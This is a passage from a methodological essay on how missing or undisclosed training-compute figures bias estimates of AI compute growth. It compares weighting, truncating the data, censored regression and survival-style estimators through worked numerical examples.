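Costa's audit of 62 systems, 35 open-weight and 27 closed, gives realistic proportions for an illustration. Suppose models come out in these proportions at every date, compute grows 4.5× a year for both types, and closed models use ten times as much compute as open ones released at the same time. At the start, every model has a compute figure. Five years later, 19 of every 27 closed models have none, while every open model still has one.

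| | Start | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with a figure | 35 | 35 |
| Closed models with a figure | 27 | 8 |
| Closed share of models with a figure | 43.5% | 18.6% |
| Mean log compute above the open-model level, models with a figure | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| The same, all models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The observed mean ends 0.25 log units below the true mean. The formula for the shortfall gives the same result, because 19/62 of the models have no compute figure and they average 1 − 0.19 = 0.81 log units above those that do. Spread over five years, the shortfall lowers the slope by 0.05 a year, from log10 4.5 = 0.653 to 0.603. The analyst therefore estimates growth of 4.0× a year instead of 4.5×, and a doubling time of 6.0 months instead of 5.5. By the end of the period, the fitted trend understates compute by a factor of about 1.8.

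In this illustration, closed models without a compute figure are the same size on average as closed models with one, so the data are missing at random given access type and date. The bias arises because open models make up a growing share of the models with figures.

The tenfold gap is an assumption, and the bias is proportional to its logarithm. If closed models used three times as much compute as open ones, growth would appear to be about 4.3× a year. The 19 in 27 is also only a proxy for the final year's proportion, because Costa's closed systems come from several years and none of those from 2026 has a compute figure. If every closed model lacked a compute figure by the end of the five years, the shortfall would be 0.44 and apparent growth would be about 3.7× a year.

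### Weighting by the disclosure rate

One way to correct for the missing figures is inverse probability weighting, which Hughes and colleagues define as an analysis that weights each complete case by the inverse of its probability of being complete. In the final year of the illustration, 8 of the 27 closed models have a figure, so each of those eight gets a weight of 27/8, or 3.375. Open models get a weight of 1. The eight closed models then count as 27, the closed share returns to 27/62, and the weighted fit recovers growth of 4.5×.

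The weights have to change over time with the disclosure rate. At the start of the period every closed model has a figure, so the correct weight for closed models is 1. If an analyst used 27/8 for closed models throughout, the closed share would start at 72% and fall to 44%, and the growth estimate would be about 3.9×, slightly less accurate than the unweighted estimate. A real analysis would therefore calculate a disclosure rate for each access type and period, or model the rate as a smooth function of date.

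Weighting assumes that, among closed models of the same date, those with compute figures are representative of those without. If the 19 without figures used more compute than the eight with them, the weighted slope is still too low. A later section tests how far that could move the trend. Weighting also reduces precision. The 43 weighted models carry about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). The eight closed models with figures hold 44% of the total weight, so a single bad estimate among them distorts the slope more than it would in an unweighted fit.

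The analyst could instead follow Hughes and colleagues' advice and add access type to the regression:

log10 C = a + b·t + c·(closed) + e

In the illustration this also gives 4.5×, because disclosure depends only on date within each type. The two corrections give different answers if the proportion of closed models changes. Suppose it rose from 20% to 60% of all releases over five years, with the same tenfold gap in compute. Average compute over all models would then grow about 5.4× a year, which weighting would recover. The regression with access type would still give 4.5×, the growth rate for a given type of model. The better choice depends on whether a forecaster wants to know about the average release or how fast a given type of developer scales up.

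Neither repair works well for the most recent period. If no closed model released in 2026 has a figure, the weight would be 27/0, which is undefined. The regression with access type still gives an estimate, but only because it assumes that training compute grows at the same rate for open and closed models. Its slope for 2026 comes entirely from open models.

### Ending the data earlier

An analyst can also end the fit before coverage gets worse. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses only notable models with compute values, 296 of them from 2017 to 2023. It leaves out 2024 because the database takes some months to catch up with new releases. Kumar and Manning were mainly concerned about truncation, but leaving out 2024 also removes many of the recent models that have a release date and no compute figure.

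In the nine-model example, every model released before year 4 has a compute figure. Fitting only the four models from years 0 to 3 gives a slope of 0.60, or growth of 4.0× a year, compared with 3.2× for all six models with figures. The shorter fit is free of disclosure bias, but its 90% interval is wider, at 2.5× to 6.4× compared with 2.6× to 3.9× for the six-model fit. It also can't detect a change in the growth rate in the last two years, which usually matter most to forecasters.

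### The running top N

Many analysts measure growth at the frontier with a *running top N*, the set of models that were among the N largest by training compute when they were released. Unreported models cause a separate problem for this method, because an analyst can't rank a model without a compute figure. When a model that belongs in the top N has no figure, the next largest model wrongly takes its place. The threshold for later models is also too low, so some that don't belong will enter the top N until a model with a figure overtakes the missing one.

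The effect is easiest to see with N = 1, where the sample contains only record-setting models. In the nine-model example, all six models with compute figures appear to set a record, so the running top 1 gives the same growth as the complete-case fit, 3.2× a year. But the year-5 model has a log compute of 26.1, and model B, from the same year, is known to exceed 26.5. If models from the same year count as simultaneous, the year-5 model never held the record. Replacing it with B, entered at its lower bound, raises the slope from 0.506 to 0.563, or 3.7× a year. Model A also displaces the year-4 model, since A exceeds 26.0 and the year-4 model has 25.6. With both replacements, the slope is 0.597, or 4.0× a year.

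That is a minimum, because higher true values for A and B would make the line steeper, and C would enter the fit only if it were larger than the record it replaced. If A were larger than both B and C, no model would set a record in year 5, and the slope through the other five models would be at least 0.71. The record therefore grows at least 4.0× a year, which is above the top of the 90% interval from the six-model fit. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the scatter.

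Weighting can't correct a running top N for missing models. The year-5 model belongs in a trend for all models, where extra weight might let it represent B and C, but it should have no weight in the record. An analyst has to decide which models with unreported compute would have qualified, and that requires bounds or estimates of each one's compute.

A missing model has less effect when N is larger. With N = 10, it changes one place in ten instead of the whole record. Epoch AI's 2024 trend study estimated growth of 5.3× a year with N = 10, and its estimates stayed between 5.15× and 5.44× for every N from 5 to 20.

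This stability is good evidence that the definition of the frontier isn't driving the result, but it is weak evidence about missing figures, because every N drew on the same database with the same gaps. If large models increasingly lack figures, models whose true rank is eleventh to twentieth will gradually fill the apparent top ten. The trend for those models can have the same slope as the trend for the true top ten but sit lower, and a sample that shifts from the higher trend to the lower one will grow more slowly than either. If the trends were 0.2 log units apart and the shift took five years, growth of 5.3× a year would be measured as 4.8×.

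A few models near the frontier can greatly change the estimated growth rate. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from Google DeepMind, used far more compute than other models of their time. Epoch AI estimated frontier growth since 2018 at 4.2× a year without them (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×) and 3.3× with them (2.8× to 4.1×). Epoch AI had good reasons to treat them as outliers, since most of their compute went into simulating games. Still, an analyst who didn't know about two similarly large models near one end of the trend could misestimate the growth rate by a similar amount.

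### How published trend studies handled absent figures

Analysts of training compute have usually estimated missing figures where they could and dropped the remaining models. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) assembled 123 milestone models. When a paper didn't give training compute, they calculated it from either the number of operations in one pass through the network or the hours of chip time used. They expected most of these estimates to be right within a factor of two, so they multiplied each by a random number between ½ and 2 when calculating confidence intervals. This adjustment accounts for errors in the figures they had, but not for the models they couldn't include.

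Sevilla and colleagues noted that closed commercial systems provided less data and that some papers left out details such as training time. They argued that adding less-cited papers evenly across an era would change the trend's intercept but not its slope, which is the constant-m(t) case. They also noted that recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so coverage probably isn't even. In their data, compute for the largest models from 2016 to 2022 doubled about every ten months, compared with about six months for the overall trend. They suggested that corporate laboratories might not have published some of their largest models. A growing number of undisclosed large models would produce such a slowdown. However, they also listed chip shortages, engineering difficulties and budget limits as possible explanations, and they had data on only 16 to 19 large-scale models.

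Two years later, the Epoch AI trend study had 333 compute estimates for notable models, up from 98 in 2022. It found growth of 4.1× a year since 2010, close to the 4.4× from the earlier data, so tripling the sample changed the result little. Epoch AI acknowledged that many models were absent from the database or had no compute estimate, and it fitted the trend without them. But the added models all had enough public information for an estimate, so we can't tell from the comparison how models without such information differ.

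As a further test, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to two closed models whose compute it had estimated. At growth of 4× to 5× a year, the largest model would have used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra fall within these ranges. This test is more useful than the larger sample because leading closed models are the most likely to be dropped. It suggests that dropping models had not seriously distorted the frontier trend by the end of 2023. It is not evidence about later years, when Epoch AI could estimate compute for fewer of the leading closed models.

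The trend study also fitted a separate line to the top models of each of three companies, which removes any bias from differences in disclosure between companies. The growth rates were 5.3× a year for OpenAI, 4.9× for Google DeepMind and 7.1× for Meta. These are close enough to the overall trend to be mildly encouraging, though the 90% interval for OpenAI ran from 2.5× to 10.2×. Separate lines don't remove the bias that arises if a company becomes more secretive about its larger models.

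Splitting compute growth into its components shows more directly how uneven gaps can bias an estimate. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated yearly growth of 1.41× in the speed of each chip, 1.69× in the number of chips and 1.53× in training time. The product of these is about 3.6×. When Epoch AI instead multiplied the three quantities for each model that had all of them and fitted a trend to the products, growth was 4.27×, close to the 4.17× it estimated directly from training compute. It attributes the lower figure to "different missingness in each variable", since each component trend came from a different set of models. The gap between 3.6× and 4.27× is about 0.07 on the log scale, somewhat more than the bias in the illustration. Some of the gap may be due to chance because the component estimates are imprecise. The 80% interval for growth in the number of chips, for example,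 runs from 1.50× to 1.91×.

### Epoch AI's checks on the effect of missing figures

Epoch AI has also examined how missing figures affect two of its results. The first compared language models developed in China with those developed elsewhere, using a database snapshot from 7 January 2025. Epoch AI started with 2,361 models and filled in speculative compute values, inferred from benchmark scores, for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then dropped every model that still lacked a date or a compute figure, which left 2,233. Removing outliers and fine-tuned models and selecting the running top ten in each group left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Compute grew 2.9× a year for the Chinese models after late 2021 and 4.8× for the others. Adding the 11 speculative values "did not noticeably change" the main results.

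This result is somewhat informative because 11 recent models could have changed the trend. Suppose the 60 non-Chinese models were spread evenly over seven years and the 11 were the most recent of them. If the 11 had averaged twice the compute predicted by the trend, they would have raised growth from 4.8× to about 5.2× a year. The imputed values must therefore have been fairly close to the trend on average, or too few of the 11 were in the final sample to affect the estimate.

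But Epoch AI compared the trend with its own estimates for those models, and the true values could be further from the trend. It also chose the 11 models for their importance and dropped the others that had no compute figure. The snapshot predates the closed releases of 2025 and 2026, so the result can't be applied to them.

Other choices in the same analysis had effects about as large as this bias. Outside China, growth was 4.8× a year for the running top ten models and 4.2× for the running top one. It was 4.4× when Epoch AI allowed shorter segments in its search for a change in the trend. Epoch AI reasonably calls its comparison insensitive to the number of top models included, since China grew more slowly either way. But the number matters to someone who needs the growth factor itself, because the difference between 4.2× and 4.8× is about 0.06 orders of magnitude a year, slightly more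 than the 0.05 lost in the illustration.

The other check, in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), compared the count of all notable base models with the count of those that had a compute value. For models released in 2023, the counts were 70 and 44. Since 2010, the full count had grown by 12% a year and the count with compute values by 18%. Extrapolating the two trends gives 88 and 61 models for 2025, and 155 and 140 for 2030. Epoch AI concluded that including the models without compute values would make little difference to its projections, because the gap between the two counts was much smaller than the gap between its low and high scenarios.

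That conclusion is about the number of future models and doesn't test the growth rate of compute per model, which the projection took as 4.6× a year in its median scenario. In 2023, 26 of the 70 models (37%) had no compute value, which leaves room for error. The counts don't show how much compute those 26 models used, but if they had used twice as much on average as the other 44, the observed mean for that year would have been about 0.11 log units too low by the shortfall formula. This would bias the slope only if the shortfall had changed over time.

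The two growth rates also imply that coverage rose from roughly a third of notable base models in 2010 to about 70% in 2025, and would reach 90% in 2030. If the missing models were larger than the rest by a constant margin, rising coverage would overstate growth, the opposite of the bias in the illustration. But the recent decline in disclosure by frontier developers makes the extrapolation to 90% doubtful. Coverage could have improved across all notable models since 2010 while getting worse for large closed ones since 2023. To tell whether dropping models biases a trend, an analyst needs the share of models without a compute figure, by year and access type, for the same set of models as the trend.

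## Censored regression

Censored regression fits a straight line, as complete-case analysis does, but also uses known bounds, such as those on models A (above 26.0) and B (above 26.5) in the nine-model example. None of the training-compute studies in the previous section used it, so the evidence on how well it works comes from other fields, mainly environmental monitoring and astronomy.

### The likelihood

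The standard version is the Tobit model, which Tobin (1958) introduced to economics in *Estimation of Relationships for Limited Dependent Variables*. According to Amemiya's *Tobit Models*, Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which can't be negative. All of his households faced the same limit, zero, but the method works just as well when each observation has its own limit, and it extends to values with both a lower and an upper limit. Nelson (1976) proposed a general form that covers the Tobit model and several related ones in *On a General Computer Algorithm for the Analysis of Models*.

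Let μ = a + b·t be the line's prediction for a model's release date, and let σ be the spread, meaning the standard deviation of models around the line. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ the standard normal cumulative probability. Each model then contributes one factor to the likelihood:

- Exact log compute y: φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ
- Lower bound L only: 1 − Φ((L − μ)/σ)
- Upper bound U only: Φ((U − μ)/σ)
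- Both bounds: Φ((U − μ)/σ) − Φ((L − μ)/σ)

The factor for an exact value y is the height of the bell curve at y. The factor for a value known only to lie in a range is the probability of falling inside that range, and the factor for a missing value is 1. The analyst looks for the a, b and σ that maximize the product of all the factors. If every value is exact, the resulting a and b are the ordinary least-squares estimates.

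### The fitting loop

Statistical software maximizes this product directly, but a simple loop gives the same answer and shows what the bounds do to the line. Statisticians call it the EM (expectation–maximization) algorithm. With the spread held fixed, it has four steps:

1. Fit a line to the exact values and use it to predict each censored model's log compute, μ.
2. Replace each censored value with its conditional mean, the average of all values the bell curve allows on the known side of the bound.
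3. Refit the line by least squares to the exact and replaced values together.
4. Return to step 2 with the new predictions, and stop when the line no longer moves.

For a lower bound L, the conditional mean is

μ + σ·λ(α), where α = (L − μ)/σ and λ(α) = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α))

The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is the average number of standard deviations by which models that exceed the bound lie above the prediction. It is large if the bound is far above the prediction and close to zero if the bound is far below it.

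For an interval, the conditional mean is μ + σ·[φ(α) − φ(β)] / [Φ(β) − Φ(α)], with β = (U − μ)/σ. For example, Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's log compute between 25.04 and 26.00, while the straight line through GPT-3 and Grok 4 predicts about 26.44 for February 2025. With σ = 0.5, the loop would assign the model a value of 25.74, or about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nearly all of this adjustment comes from the upper limit, because the line already makes values below 25.04 very unlikely.

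An analyst who also wants to estimate the spread needs a correction, because the replacement values are averages and scatter less than the true values would. For each lower-bounded model, the analyst should add σ²·(1 + α·λ) to the sum of squares instead of the squared distance between the replacement value and the line. Without this correction, the estimated spread shrinks with each pass and the final interval is too narrow.

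### The nine-model example

The calculation is easy to check by hand if the spread is held at 0.5. The complete-case line predicts 25.68 for model A in year 4. A's bound of 26.0 is 0.65 standard deviations higher, where the standard normal density is 0.323 and the probability of exceeding the bound is 0.258. Their ratio, λ, is 1.25, so the replacement value is 25.68 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 26.30. The same steps give 26.80 for model B.

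Refitting is quick too. The mean release year of the eight models (the six exact ones plus A and B) is 3, the squared deviations in year sum to 24, and the least-squares slope reduces to

b = (A + 2B − 65.9) / 24

where A and B stand for the two replacement values.

| Pass | Predicted A | Predicted B | Replaced A | Replaced B | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.68 | 26.18 | 26.30 | 26.80 | 0.584 |
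| 2 | 25.91 | 26.49 | 26.37 | 26.90 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 25.94 | 26.53 | 26.38 | 26.91 | 0.596 |
| 4 | 25.94 | 26.54 | 26.38 | 26.91 | 0.596 |

The first pass makes most of the correction. The loop converges to a slope of 0.596, which corresponds to growth by a factor of 3.9 per year and a doubling time of about six months.

| Treatment of A, B and C | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all three | 0.506 | 3.2× |
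| Enter A and B at their bounds as if exact, drop C | 0.546 | 3.5× |
| Censored regression, nothing assumed about C | 0.596 | 3.9× |
| Censored regression, C given an invented bound of 26.1 | 0.611 | 4.1× |

The slope in the second row is a useful minimum. The slope increases with both A and B, and both true values lie above their bounds, so a least-squares line through the true values of these eight models would have a slope of at least 0.546, however the points are scattered. The complete-case slope is below that minimum. Entering the bounds as exact values still gives a poor estimate, because it puts both models at the lowest values they could have.

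Including model C in the loop without a bound wouldn't change the third row, because C's conditional mean would equal the fitted line's prediction, and a point on the line doesn't change the fit.

The last row shows the result of inventing a lower bound for C by copying the largest exact figure, 26.1. A lower bound can only push the line up, and C is in the final year, where this has the most effect on the slope. The invented bound therefore raises the growth estimate, even though it looks cautious because the line already predicts 26.54 for year 5 and gives C an 81% chance of exceeding 26.1. Copying B's bound of 26.5 instead would raise growth to 4.2×.

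A genuine upper bound on a model's compute lowers its replacement value. If the analyst established that B's developer could not have exceeded the hardware ceiling of 26.89 calculated earlier, B would be interval-censored between 26.5 and 26.89. Its replacement value would fall from 26.91 to 26.68, and estimated growth would fall to 3.8×.

With a spread of 0.5, the 90% interval for the growth factor is 2.6× to 5.9×. The complete-case interval of 2.6× to 3.9× is narrower because it uses the smaller spread of the six exact values, 0.17. In the censored fit, A and B each provide about two-thirds as much information about the line as an exact value would.

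### Loose bounds

As with GPT-4.1 earlier, a lower bound well below the line has little effect on the fit. Suppose the line predicts 25.8, the spread is 0.6 and the bound is 25.0. The probability of exceeding the bound is Φ(0.8/0.6) = 0.91. Raising the line by 0.1 would increase this only to 0.93, which barely improves the likelihood. If the bound were 26.4, the same shift would raise the probability from 0.16 to 0.20, an increase of more than a quarter. The replacement value is 25.91 with the bound at 25.0 and 26.72 with the bound at 26.4.

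When the latest models have only loose bounds, the estimate of the recent trend therefore depends almost entirely on the straight-line assumption. *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach* (Sköld, 2023) gives an example from pesticide monitoring. Sweden phased out lindane from the 1970s and banned it in 1989. Its concentration in Baltic herring fell steadily until the mid-2000s, when it reached the lowest level laboratories could quantify. At one site, the last value above that limit dates from 2008. The Tobit estimate of the yearly decline settled within a few years of that date, because the fitted line was by then below the limit and further reports of "below the limit" added almost nothing. Sköld notes that nobody can formally test whether the decline stayed log-linear after the last measured value.

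Training compute is rising, and its censored values are lower bounds. If every closed model from 2026 onwards were known only to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a censored regression would extend the older growth rate and could not detect a slowdown or a moderate acceleration.

### Entering a substitute value

When a laboratory reports a value below the detection limit, many environmental scientists substitute a fixed fraction of that limit, usually half. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, calls this the most common practice in environmental chemistry and argues that it should generally be unacceptable in research because it can hide real relationships and create false ones.

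Helsel (2022), in *Two Things I've Learned in 43 Years of Environmental Statistics*, uses small datasets whose true values he knew to show how substitution distorts results. In one, replacing the lowest 60% of values with half of a single detection limit lowered the standard deviation from 1.02 to 0.84. In another, he censored paired measurements at two limits, 3 and 1, and substituted 1.5 and 0.5. The substituted points formed two flat lines, and the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.55. He also cites Thompson and Nelson (2003), who found that substituting half the limit for a censored outcome gave slopes too close to zero, with standard errors so small that the error in the slopes is harder to notice.

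These are teaching examples, so the size of the errors won't carry over to compute trends. The direction of the error also depends on the value entered. In a simulated regression in *Lasso regularization for left-censored Gaussian outcome and high-dimensional predictors*, entering the limit and entering half the limit produced the two lines furthest from the true one, with errors in opposite directions. A lower bound on compute has no natural midpoint, since there is usually no upper bound. An analyst substituting a value has to use the bound itself, which is certain to be too low, or guess a multiple of it.

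Substitution distorts a trend most when the limits follow their own pattern over time. Detection limits usually fall as instruments improve, and Helsel shows that entering half of each limit can produce a downward trend in a river where nothing changed. A fixed limit can also distort a trend. In Sköld's lindane data, the trend estimated by substitution shrank towards zero with each added year of values below the limit. Estimated compute growth would flatten in the same way if an analyst entered each new closed model at 10²⁵ FLOP while actual compute kept rising.

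Sköld also simulated a change in reporting practice, similar to when frontier developers stopped disclosing details. Each dataset covered 20 years with ten samples a year and no real trend, and a reporting limit applied only from the second decade. The limit censored between 25% and 75% of values, depending on the scenario. After substitution, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate raised false alarms in up to 100% of datasets. Dropping the censored values also worked poorly throughout. Tobit regression gave nearly unbiased trend estimates, and its false alarm rate was about right as long as the samples were independent.

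### The spread

The spread matters much more in a censored regression than in ordinary least squares, where it affects the width of the interval and leaves the slope alone. Here it determines how far above its bound a censored model is likely to be. The example gives a different growth factor for each assumed spread:

| Spread (σ) | Slope | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.546 | 3.5× |
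| 0.17 (residual standard deviation of the six exact values) | 0.558 | 3.6× |
| 0.22 (maximum-likelihood estimate, using the bounds) | 0.563 | 3.7× |
| 0.50 | 0.596 | 3.9× |
| 1.00 | 0.657 | 4.5× |

With almost no spread, the censored fit is the same as entering the bounds as exact values.

A spread of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy to follow, but it is probably too large, since the 90% interval for the spread of the six exact values is 0.11 to 0.40. A serious analysis of these nine models would estimate the spread along with the line, which gives a growth factor of 3.7×, with an approximate 90% interval of 3.1× to 4.3×. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the spread in small samples (on the six exact values alone it gives 0.14 instead of 0.17) and because the interval treats the estimated spread as if it were known. With so few models,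 it is better to publish the growth factor for several spreads than for one.

The spread may also change over time. If recent models vary more widely than older ones, perhaps because the compute gap between the largest closed developers and everyone else has grown, a single σ for the whole period will be too small for the years with most of the bounds. The replacement values, and usually the slope, will then be too low. Letting σ vary with release date can fix this in a large dataset, but there are too few recent exact figures to estimate that variation well.

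### Non-normal scatter and shared deviations

Censored regression, unlike ordinary least squares, needs normally distributed scatter to get the slope right on average, because it uses the normal distribution to estimate how far beyond the bound a model's compute is likely to lie. There may be no exact values in that region to check the distribution against.

The shape of the distribution matters most for bounds far above the line. With a spread of 0.5 and a bound 1.0 above the prediction, models above the bound average 0.19 above it under a normal distribution, or about 1.5 times the bound's compute. Under a Laplace distribution with the same spread but heavier tails, they average 0.35 above it, or about 2.3 times the bound's compute. For a bound only 0.32 above the prediction, like those of A and B on the complete-case line, the two averages differ by only 0.05.

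Mixing open and closed models is a likely source of non-normal scatter in real data. If closed models use several times as much compute on average, the distribution could have two humps, and nearly all the lower bounds would be for models in the upper one. Adding access type to the regression handles this better than assuming a heavier-tailed distribution, provided enough closed models have exact compute figures to locate the upper hump. Survival-style estimators, covered in the next section, do not assume normality.

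The likelihood also assumes that models deviate from the line independently of one another. Sköld's herring data violate this assumption because fish caught in the same year share conditions. In seven lindane series, variation between years accounted for 40% to 93% of the total variance, and Tobit regression, which does not account for it, gave intervals that were too narrow. Similarly, models from one developer in the same year share chips, budgets and training methods. If A and B came from the same company, the two bounds would be weaker evidence of faster growth than they appear. Sköld's remedy is a mixed model, which adds a random deviation common to everything in a group. For compute, the groups could be developers or developer-years.

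### Bounds that are really judgements

The fit treats every bound as true, so a false lower bound pulls the line upward, and the pull gets stronger the further the bound is above the line. With a standard deviation of 0.5, if a model's lower bound is 1.5 above the prediction, the loop fills in a compute value 1.64 above the prediction.

Many published ranges are judgements too uncertain to enter as interval-censored data, because an interval-censored entry rules out values outside the range. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI reasons from the likely scale of earlier Claude models that training "probably" took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the true value could lie outside that range.

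An analyst who wants to use a judgement of this kind can soften the bound. Suppose an evaluator would conclude "above L" for 90% of the models that really are above L and for 10% of those below it. If S is the probability of exceeding L under the line, the factor becomes

0.9·S + 0.1·(1 − S)

Applying this to both A and B lowers growth from 3.9× to 3.8×, so softening a plausible bound has little effect on the estimate. The effect is much larger for an implausible bound. The bound 1.5 above the prediction now gives a replacement value only 0.02 above the prediction, because under the fit the judgement is probably a mistake. The 90% and 10% are guesses, but an analyst could check them by having evaluators judge models with disclosed compute before seeing the figures.

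### Errors in the exact values

*Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (Kelly, 2007) examines regression when values treated as exact contain errors. Astronomers often measure both variables imprecisely and can give only an upper limit for sources too faint to detect. Kelly simulated 100 sources with a true slope of 0.5 and measurement errors about as large as the real variation in each variable. He recorded any source measured below a threshold as an upper limit, which left 29 detections and 71 upper limits.

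Standard censored regression, which ignores measurement error, estimated the slope at 0.229 with a standard error of 0.077. That is less than half the true value and about 3.5 standard errors below it. Kelly's Bayesian method, which models the measurement error, gave a 95% range of roughly 0 to 2.0. This range includes the true value but is too wide to show much more than that the slope is probably positive. These results come from a single simulated dataset, which Kelly describes as a rather extreme case.

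Most of this bias shouldn't affect compute trends, because their explanatory variable is release date, which analysts usually know to the day. Error in the explanatory variable flattens a regression line even without censoring. By Kelly's formula, an error variance equal to the variable's true variance halves the slope, which here would give 0.25.

When release dates are exact, only the compute figures have measurement error, and Kelly's likelihood accounts for it by increasing the variance in the bell curve. For a model with an estimated compute figure, the variance becomes σ² + s², where s is the standard error of the estimate. Dividing the half-widths of Epoch AI's 90% error bands by 1.645 gives s of about 0.30 for "Confident", 0.61 for "Likely" and 0.91 for "Speculative". If σ is 0.5, a speculative estimate gets about a third of the weight of a confident one.

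In Kelly's data, a source counts as undetected if its *measured* brightness falls below the threshold, so the probability for censored values must also include measurement error. But a bound derived from a developer's cost statement concerns the model's true compute, so its likelihood factor should use σ alone. An analyst who ignores errors in the compute figures will estimate a spread that includes both real variation and estimation error. Using that inflated spread for the bounds makes the replacement values, and therefore the growth rate, somewhat too high.

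### Lists selected by compute

Kelly applies the censored method only to samples selected without regard to the outcome variable. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is not such a sample, because models are included based on their training compute, the outcome variable. In the early years only unusually large models exceed the threshold, which makes the fitted line start too high and rise too slowly.

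The data are truncated as well as censored, because the list includes only models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard correction divides each model's likelihood factor by the probability that a model released on its date would exceed that threshold. For models known only to exceed it, such as GPT-4.1 and o3, the uncorrected factor is that same probability, so the corrected factor is exactly 1 and they have no effect on the growth estimate. They can contribute only if the analyst finds a lower bound above 10²⁵ FLOP for their compute, or adds them to a dataset that includes models below the threshold.

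## Survival-style estimators

Survival-style estimators replace the normal distribution in censored regression with the observed scatter of the models that have exact compute figures. They come from fields such as medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends, so researchers know only that they survived at least that long.

### From survival times to log compute

To apply these methods to a compute trend, the analyst treats log compute as the survival time and release date as an explanatory variable, like a patient's age. A model with an exact compute figure corresponds to a patient whose date of death is recorded, and a model with only a lower bound corresponds to a patient who is still alive.

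To handle upper bounds, the analyst first multiplies every log compute value by −1, which turns an upper bound of 25.0 into a lower bound of −25.0, and then reverses the sign of the fitted slope at the end. This works only if the bounds are all upper or all lower. Astronomers use the same method for objects too faint to detect. Isobe and Feigelson's *Survival Analysis, or What to Do with Upper Limits in Astronomical Surveys* gives the example of quasar studies in which more than half of the X-ray observations are upper limits.

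### Kaplan-Meier

The Kaplan-Meier estimator reconstructs the distribution of a set of values when some are right-censored. It assumes all the values come from one distribution, which isn't true of log compute because compute rises every year. The analyst therefore applies it to the models' deviations from a trend line.

The analyst gives every model equal weight, then works upwards from the smallest deviation. A model with an exact value keeps its weight. When the analyst reaches a censored model, they divide its weight, including any shares it has received, equally among all the models with larger recorded deviations.

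Suppose the bound on model A in the nine-model example were 25.8 instead of 26.0, and B and C were excluded. The complete-case line predicts 25.675 for A's year, so A's deviation is at least +0.125. Only two of the models with exact values have larger deviations, +0.142 and +0.230. Each of the seven models starts with a weight of 1/7, and A's weight is split equally between those two, raising each to 3/14. A's expected deviation is the average of their deviations, +0.186.

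The usual formula gives the same weights. The estimated probability that a deviation exceeds e is

S(e) = ∏ (1 − 1/n_j)

where the product runs over the exact deviations up to e, and n_j is the number of models whose recorded deviation is at least as large as the j-th. In the illustration, S is 3/7 after the four smallest exact values and 3/14 after the fifth.

### Turnbull's version for intervals

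Kaplan-Meier can't combine lower bounds, upper bounds and intervals. Turnbull's estimator can, by repeating a similar redistribution until the weights settle:

1. List the places where weight can go, which are the exact values and the narrowest stretches where the known ranges overlap.
2. Give each place equal weight.
3. Divide each model's weight among the places inside its range, in proportion to their current weights.
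4. Average over all the models to get new weights, and return to step 3.

In an example with four models, two have known deviations of 0 and 0.2, the third's deviation is known only to lie between −0.1 and 0.3, and the fourth's is known only to exceed 0.1. The method puts all the weight on the two exact values. The weight on 0 starts at 1/2, falls with each iteration to 3/8 and then 11/32, and converges to 1/3. If an interval contains no exact value, the method can determine the interval's total weight but not how that weight is distributed within it.

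### Buckley-James regression

Buckley-James regression turns these weights into a trend line. Miller and Halpern (1982), in *Regression with censored data*, describe it as, in spirit, a nonparametric version of the EM algorithm, the loop behind censored regression. The analyst

1. fits a line by least squares, treating every bound as an exact value,
2. calculates each model's deviation from the line and the Kaplan-Meier weights,
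3. replaces each censored value with the line's prediction plus the weighted average of the larger deviations,
4. refits the line and returns to step 2.

The estimator differs from the normal-model loop only in step 3, where it uses observed deviations instead of the bell curve. According to *High breakdown point robust regression with censored data* (2008), two later teams proved that the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true slope as the sample grows.

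The loop does not always converge, because the weights jump whenever two models change places in the ranking, and the slope can then alternate between two values. Miller and Halpern also note that the standard formula for the slope's variance has no firm theoretical basis, although simulations support it.

### When no observed value lies above the bounds

The nine-model example shows how the method tends to fail on compute data. The table gives the deviations from the six-model line and omits model C because it has no bound.

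| Model | Deviation | Kaplan-Meier weight |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | −0.152 | 1/8 |
| Year 5 | −0.081 | 1/8 |
| Year 4 | −0.075 | 1/8 |
| Year 2 | −0.064 | 1/8 |
| Year 1 | +0.142 | 1/8 |
| Year 3 | +0.230 | 1/8 |
| B | above +0.319 | passes 1/8 to A |
| A | above +0.325 | 1/4, with nowhere to go |

Both bounds lie above every observed deviation. B's weight can be moved only to A, and there is no larger value to move A's weight to, so a quarter of the total weight cannot be assigned to any value in the distribution. Step 3 requires an average over that quarter, which cannot be calculated from the data.

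The usual convention, which Miller and Halpern follow, is to treat the largest deviation as exact even if it is a bound. A then stays at 26.0, B moves from 26.5 to 26.506, and the first-step slope is

b = (26.0 + 2 × 26.506 − 65.9) / 24 = 0.546

This matches the minimum slope from the previous section, which came from treating both bounds as exact values. Repeating the loop raises the slope only to 0.550, or growth of 3.5× a year, so the convention produces almost the lowest growth rate that the bounds allow.

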